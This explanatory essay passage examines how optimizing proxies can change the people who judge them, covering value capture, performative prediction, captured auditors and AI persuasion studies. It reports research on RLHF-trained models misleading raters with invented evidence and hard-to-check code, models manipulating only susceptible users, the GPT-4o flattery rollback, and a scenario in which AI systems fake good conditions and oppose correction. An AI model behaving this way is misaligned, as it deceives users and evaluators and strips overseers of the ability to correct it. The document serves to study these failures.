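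If societies correct themselves this way, they do so slowly. Inglehart argues that basic values largely reflect the conditions people knew before adulthood, so they change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. A company, by contrast, can change its product's optimization target within weeks. The surveys measure only priorities, so they don't show that post-materialists repaired any damage caused by the pursuit of growth.

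Public opinion can respond faster, and political scientists compare it to a thermostat. In an example from *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, if people want more defence spending and the government provides it, their demand for further increases falls.

This can happen even when nobody's goals have changed. Suppose parents' welfare is always the square root of exam performance plus the square root of curiosity. When both are at 5, a small gain in either adds the same amount of welfare. When exam performance is at 8 and curiosity is at 1, a small gain in curiosity adds 2.8 times as much as an equal gain in exam performance. A pollster would then find parents calling for more curiosity, although their welfare formula is the same as before. Inglehart likens the scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility, in which each extra unit of something is worth less than the last.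 People push back against the proxy whether their goals or their circumstances have changed, but if only their circumstances have changed, the original yardstick is still the right one and there is no need to choose among the three.

### When people come to want the proxy

The opposite change, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, conceals the damage. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, and who enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. Value capture occurs when that version, unaltered, comes to dominate the person's reasoning.

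Two of his relative's friends refused to go to the opera on a European holiday because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. His larger example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, students often had to decide what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools specialized in research and others in corporate work or in serving poor communities. The rankings depended mostly on entrants' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools with unusual missions fell in the rankings and lost donations if they kept those missions, so most gave them up. Many students came to want simply to attend the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

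The administrators and the students did similar things for different reasons. An administrator who resents the rankings but chases them is responding to an incentive and can still see what the school has lost, while a student who has only ever thought of a law school as a rank has no reason to miss what was lost. Capture can also happen without any incentive. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how crude the ranking was. According to Nguyen, governments largely ignored the report and became deeply invested in their rank, though no reward depended on it.

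People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone might count steps to get fitter, check after a few months whether they feel any better, and drop the tracker if they don't. They are still judging the step count by the richer value. Nguyen doesn't claim that capture is always wrong, since a ready-made value is clear and motivating, even though it doesn't fit the particular person. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear exactly what, because a proxy can also help people decide when the real value is too complicated to measure. The model he examines keeps the true utility function fixed, so it can't represent people who have stopped wanting what the proxy leaves out.

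Economists usually assume that markets serve people's wants without shaping them. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviews the evidence against this assumption and identifies five ways economic institutions change preferences. Institutions affect how people interpret a choice, how much they do things for their own sake rather than for a reward, which social norms survive, what tasks people spend their days on, and how children and adults learn values from others. Lucas's critique was that a new policy changes what people expect, and Bowles adds that it may also change what they want. If it does, economists can neither predict the policy's effects accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

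Bowles counts a preference as changed only if the new preference also explains what a person does in other settings. A bank's loan officer who signs more loans because of a bonus has not necessarily changed preferences, since the officer might stop after moving to a bank without bonuses. In one experiment that Bowles cites, by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes to family and society, although nobody had mentioned either subject. But he concedes that little of the evidence would convince a determined sceptic. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives can either weaken or reinforce people's concern for others.

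In a large experiment with chatbots, people wanted something more while they enjoyed it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a language model to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

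Yet people who had used the warm versions felt more distress at parting from them and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on average. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used the cold versions. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more of them to show this pattern.

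A company that judged its chatbot by demand would count these users as a success. This is weaker than value capture, because the participants didn't adopt a number as their goal, and their own falling ratings revealed the problem. Much of the rise in distress also came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. But the experiment shows that two measures of "what people want now" can move in opposite directions, even within one month.

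### Learning, noise and capture

A departure from the original measure can be an improvement. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He enjoyed the sport much more once he began to look for elegant climbs instead. Similarly, a friend introduced him to jazz, and he later found his own reasons for loving it. In both cases he got the first version of the value from someone else and adjusted it through experience. Students who accept a ranking as it stands don't make that adjustment. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing people for the better can be the whole purpose of a tutoring or therapy system.

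*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes a rubric for deciding whether an AI has distorted someone's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the person has thought the new view through and feels that it is authentically theirs, or if it follows from correcting a factual mistake. This is a sensible start, but someone whose values an AI has distorted may also feel that the new values are their own. This is a practical problem, because *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that even short conversations can shift moral judgements.

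Some apparent changes in people's goals are noise rather than learning or capture. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases over several sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case around 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied roughly at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but we can't tell them apart from choices alone. The same problem would arise if a survey found that parents gave exams slightly more weight than they did last year.

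Better evidence would come from people who have lived with both alternatives. Parents who have had one child at an exam-focused school and another at a freer one know more about the choice than they did before either child started. If they still prefer the exam-focused school, their new weights deserve more trust than their old ones. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to like the colder chatbots more over the month, so a developer that relied on first-day ratings would have underestimated their eventual appeal.

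## Optimization that changes those who judge it

Parents may continue to value curiosity as much as exam results but misjudge how much a school encourages it. They can't sit in on lessons, so they judge by the projects pupils bring to an open day. A school that depends on good reviews has its teachers finish the projects. If the ministry then adds parents' reviews to try to repair its exam-based rating, it builds the new proxy from judgements the school has already distorted.

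That school altered the evaluators' information. A company can also alter evaluators' incentives or independence, for example by choosing and paying its own auditor or by supplying the only software that can read its accounts. In each case the evaluators judge less well, so the next proxy built on their judgements is worse, and optimizing it rewards more distortion. The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law covers the deliberate cases, but the loop can also arise unintentionally. A training method that reinforces whatever raters approve of will also reinforce answers that mislead them into approving. The loop can't start in the basic laboratory experiment because the gold model is fixed.

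### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler loop, in which acting on a prediction changes the data used to make the next one. In one of its examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it expects to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new records and finds that such applicants are indeed risky.

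They write θ for the model, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. Each retraining picks

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ(t))

so the new model fits the data that the old model produced.

Suppose that 4 percent of a bank's borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by half a point. The bank's first model predicts 4 percent, and 6 percent default. The retrained model predicts 6 percent, and 7 percent default. The next predictions are 7 and 7.5 percent, and later ones approach 8 percent. A prediction of 8 percent is correct, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

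They proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. If the bank penalizes squared errors, γ/β is 1. The bank's ε is 0.5, so each retraining halves the remaining distance to 8 percent. If each extra point of predicted defaults caused more than one extra point of actual defaults, the predictions would move further from the stable value with each retraining.

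Retraining can also go back and forth forever if people react strongly enough in the opposite direction to the prediction. Suppose a traffic app predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The retrained app predicts a clear road, and drivers crowd onto it. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample of this form, in which no stable model exists. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

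A stable model can still be a bad one. If the bank predicted no defaults and charged everyone the lowest rate, only 4 percent would default, half as many as at the stable point. The bank's own measure, average squared error, would also improve, from about 0.07 to 0.04. But the bank would never reach this model by retraining, because the prediction of zero is wrong and the next model would correct it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They proved that, for suitable loss functions, stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with higher sensitivity, still below the limit γ/β, in which retraining settles on the model with the highest loss.

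The optimal model may not be good for the people it describes either. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, two groups shift their behaviour towards whatever the model predicts. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on predictions of 75 and 25 percent, which come true. The lowest loss comes from predicting 83 and 17 percent, which pushes the actual rates to about 77 and 23. Exaggerating the difference between the groups lowers the loss because people within each group then behave more alike, which makes them easier to predict. Stuart Russell similarly claims that algorithms that maximize clicks make people more predictable.

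Checking accuracy may not reveal any of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while no feasible computation can distinguish their predictions from what happens. A regulator who checked only whether the bank's 8 percent was accurate would find nothing wrong.

The theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. That may be reasonable for borrowers, who face a new interest rate whenever they apply for a loan, but it is less so for an audit firm whose most careful staff have resigned. Restoring last year's bonus scheme would not bring them back, so the condition ε < γ/β can't establish that such a firm would recover.

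### Raters who approve wrong answers

Gao and colleagues said the main limitation of their work was that their experiment could not include answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied that failure with human raters and two small models of the time. One model answered questions about passages of several thousand words and argued for its answers. Raters had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The other model wrote programs, which raters had ten minutes to check. The researchers already knew the correct results.

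After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the task and the reward, but the answers were barely more correct. The raters also made more mistakes, and in one condition their error rate on questions with two possible answers rose from 43 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed simple tests and avoided the errors people usually look for.

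A curve of human approval would have shown steady improvement in these experiments, but the target was roughly flat. The experiments are therefore evidence of a growing gap between approval and the target, not of overoptimization. The raters hadn't changed, but the answers they saw were harder to judge. People with more time could still judge them, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit.

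Also in 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users while behaving normally with the others, even when the susceptible group was very small. This behavior can be easy to miss in averages and small samples. If one user in fifty is susceptible, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no susceptible users.

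OpenAI ran into a milder version the next year, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new model. OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

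Users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test of whether training had worked, so the trial could not easily detect a model that had become too good at winning approval. People outside the trial noticed within days, partly because the flattery was so crude. As with George Dantzig's vinegar diet, the failure was obvious and easy to reverse.

### How far AI can persuade its judges

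More skilful influence might be harder to notice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the political conversations, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it with a persuader. The AI models moved opinion about 6 percentage points further than professional canvassers and about 5 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI also increased charitable donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

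The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to people's impression that the persuader had lied (a correlation of only 0.05).

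Those findings are a problem for any evaluator who judges by argument. An optimizer that can produce claims faster than anyone can check them can win approval without improving anything. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) similarly found no consistent advantage for the truth when models were told to argue for or against conspiracy theories. However, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

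Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deception. A regulator who is persuaded by good evidence is doing the job properly, and the loop gets worse only if the evaluator becomes less accurate.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading matters more for voters than for raters. A voter may have months to forget a conversation before an election, but a rater scores an answer immediately after reading it, and training uses that score whatever the rater thinks later.

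The strongest evidence against large effects on the public comes from a field experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to have the kind of conversation that persuades them.

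Other evidence points the same way. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports that participants found AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but donated no differently whether they got advice from an AI, advice from a human, or no advice. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had gained a superhuman power to persuade, people should have seen its effects outside experiments by now, and they haven't.

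Voters and customers can ignore a chatbot or change the subject, but paid evaluators often can't, because reading the case for a product or a decision is their job. Their position is closer to that of participants in the one open conversation than in the eight covert weeks. They may also use AI in their own work, as participants did in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty experts in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip had determined which one the agent would favour.

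The experts went along with the agent 86 percent of the time. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated its arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Either method was acceptable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. But if a bank's supervisors relied on an agent that consistently favoured the bank, they might favour it in their reports too and sincerely describe this as their own judgement.

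### Evaluators paid by those they evaluate

Contracts in some industries created a similar dependence long before AI. Companies that sell bonds usually pay a rating agency to estimate how likely they are to repay, so the agencies' customers are the companies they judge. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, and many people called for more competition. Then a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival.

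Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch grew, ratings from the two older agencies went up and became less informative. They corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and predicted default less accurately. An earlier draft, *Reputation and competition*, proposed that agencies had maintained quality partly to protect their reputations, and that competition weakened this discipline. An agency with few rivals can afford to lose a customer over a harsh rating, but customers can leave more easily when there are more rivals.

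Bae, Kang and Wang later contested the finding, arguing that Fitch had grown in industries that differed in other ways. They found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for those differences. Becker and Milbourn's explanation still fits the evidence from English hospitals, where the effect of competition depended on how hospitals could win business. Because issuers choose their rating agency, a new rival can succeed by being lenient, whereas it could succeed by predicting defaults better if investors chose and paid the agencies.

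An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about how auditors' reports are affected by who pays them. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and could choose which ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when 59 percent actually did, so at least 52 percent of plants exceeded the limit but were reported as compliant.

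For two years, Duflo and colleagues assigned an auditor to each plant in a randomly chosen group, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants were falsely reported as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution.

That last result is rare because it concerns the target, not only the quality of the measure. The legal limit and the substances auditors measured stayed the same, but once the auditors were more independent, polluting less became a better way to get a good report. Random assignment makes the experiment much more convincing than the credit rating study, where Fitch's growth merely coincided with worse ratings. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of assigning auditors from the effect of checking their work.

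### Five reasons why correction might stop

In Gujarat, a regulator was still willing to test a better system. Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems pursue measurable goals across the economy, becomes permanent only if people eventually lose the ability to make such corrections. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why they might.

One obstacle to abandoning a flawed proxy is a collective action problem. A police chief who gave up a cheap but biased program for predicting crime would probably report more crime than other chiefs, and might lose the job. Another obstacle is regulatory capture, since companies that profit from a proxy will lobby to keep it. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while it faced new regulation. It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong. AI systems will be improving whatever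 people can measure clearly, so defenders of the system will have good numbers to cite, while its critics may have only a vague feeling that life should be better.

The other two are harder to reverse. People may become dependent on AI, much as they now depend on electricity. If AI replaced most doctors and lawyers, many medical and law schools would close, and within a generation few people would be able to take the work back. AI systems may also oppose correction. Some might merely make conditions look better than they are. More general systems could cut funding for research into alternatives or divide the people trying to organize a response.

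Clarke finds most of these mechanisms in history. Farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered foragers and displaced them, and after some generations the farmers could no longer feed themselves without crops. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns, because rivals with guns devastated tribes without them. Together the tribes lost much of their control over the country, and the British, once established, took more through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

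Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he broadly agreed and thought the New Zealand comparison fitted well. He expected dependency and opposition to matter more than the other three. He also questioned the policing example, because he wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, reject a biased program if the alternative were biased officers and more crime. Clarke conceded the point, but added that adopting such a program could entrench it or set a precedent for more harmful ones.

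They also disagreed about how easily people could catch an AI system that tampers with its own measurements. Clarke thought it would be harder than catching human officials. Shah answered that researchers can inspect a machine learning system more easily than a human brain, so replacing individual people with AI shouldn't make much difference, though replacing a whole institution with one system probably would. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke added that competition might push companies away from replacing people one for one and towards designs that are harder to understand.

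The evidence from existing institutions fits Shah's ranking. An honest auditor in Gujarat risked losing clients to dishonest ones, which is a collective action problem, and false reports obscured how much the plants polluted. An experiment with new rules for choosing and paying auditors substantially improved the situation, which shows that people can overcome these milder obstacles. It did not test the two that worry Shah most, because the plants didn't need dishonest auditors to operate and nobody managed to block the experiment. Clarke chose precedents in which correction failed, and he suggests that someone should also look for cases in which it succeeded.

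### Whether the laboratory curve is too optimistic

The formula for several rounds of retraining assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. With the invented coefficients used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.3, each round of distance 5 adds about 2.6 to the gold reward, and five rounds add about 12.9. If each round instead makes the evaluators easier to fool, so that b rises by 0.1 after each one, the first four rounds add 2.6, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, and the fifth subtracts 0.6. The total after five rounds is then 4.9, and the gold reward has passed a turning point that the original formula would not predict.

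The damage might also be invisible to the people involved. Gao and colleagues could see the gold reward fall because the policy could not fool the gold model. In a society, evaluators who were becoming easier to fool might report steady progress, as the raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would have.

But b could just as well fall between rounds, because evaluators also learn. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation gives people some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, on topics chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them. The laboratory curve predicts too good an outcome where optimization damages evaluators' judgement faster than they can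 repair it. Nobody has measured the two rates for any industry, so there is no way to correct the curve's coefficients for this effect.

Independent evaluators can break the feedback loop, but additional evaluators aren't necessarily independent. In one of Wen and colleagues' conditions, raters approved about 70 percent of wrong answers after training. If two raters made such mistakes independently, both would approve about 49 percent of the wrong answers. But if one rater misses an invented quotation, another with the same three minutes and the same passage will probably miss it too, so the improvement would be smaller. A second rater who had more time, or who searched the passage for the quotation, would help more. For the same reason, a bank regulator gains little from a second opinion if both reviewers rely on the AI agent that the bank uses.

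Measurement also has to stay independent once its results have consequences, as they would if the EU used cars' fuel meters to set fines. In Gujarat, auditors' reports had consequences from the start, so the researchers had to protect the auditors from the plants' influence and check the auditors' work.

Someone must then act on what the evaluators find. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, and the EU has been slow to correct the official figures for plug-in hybrids.
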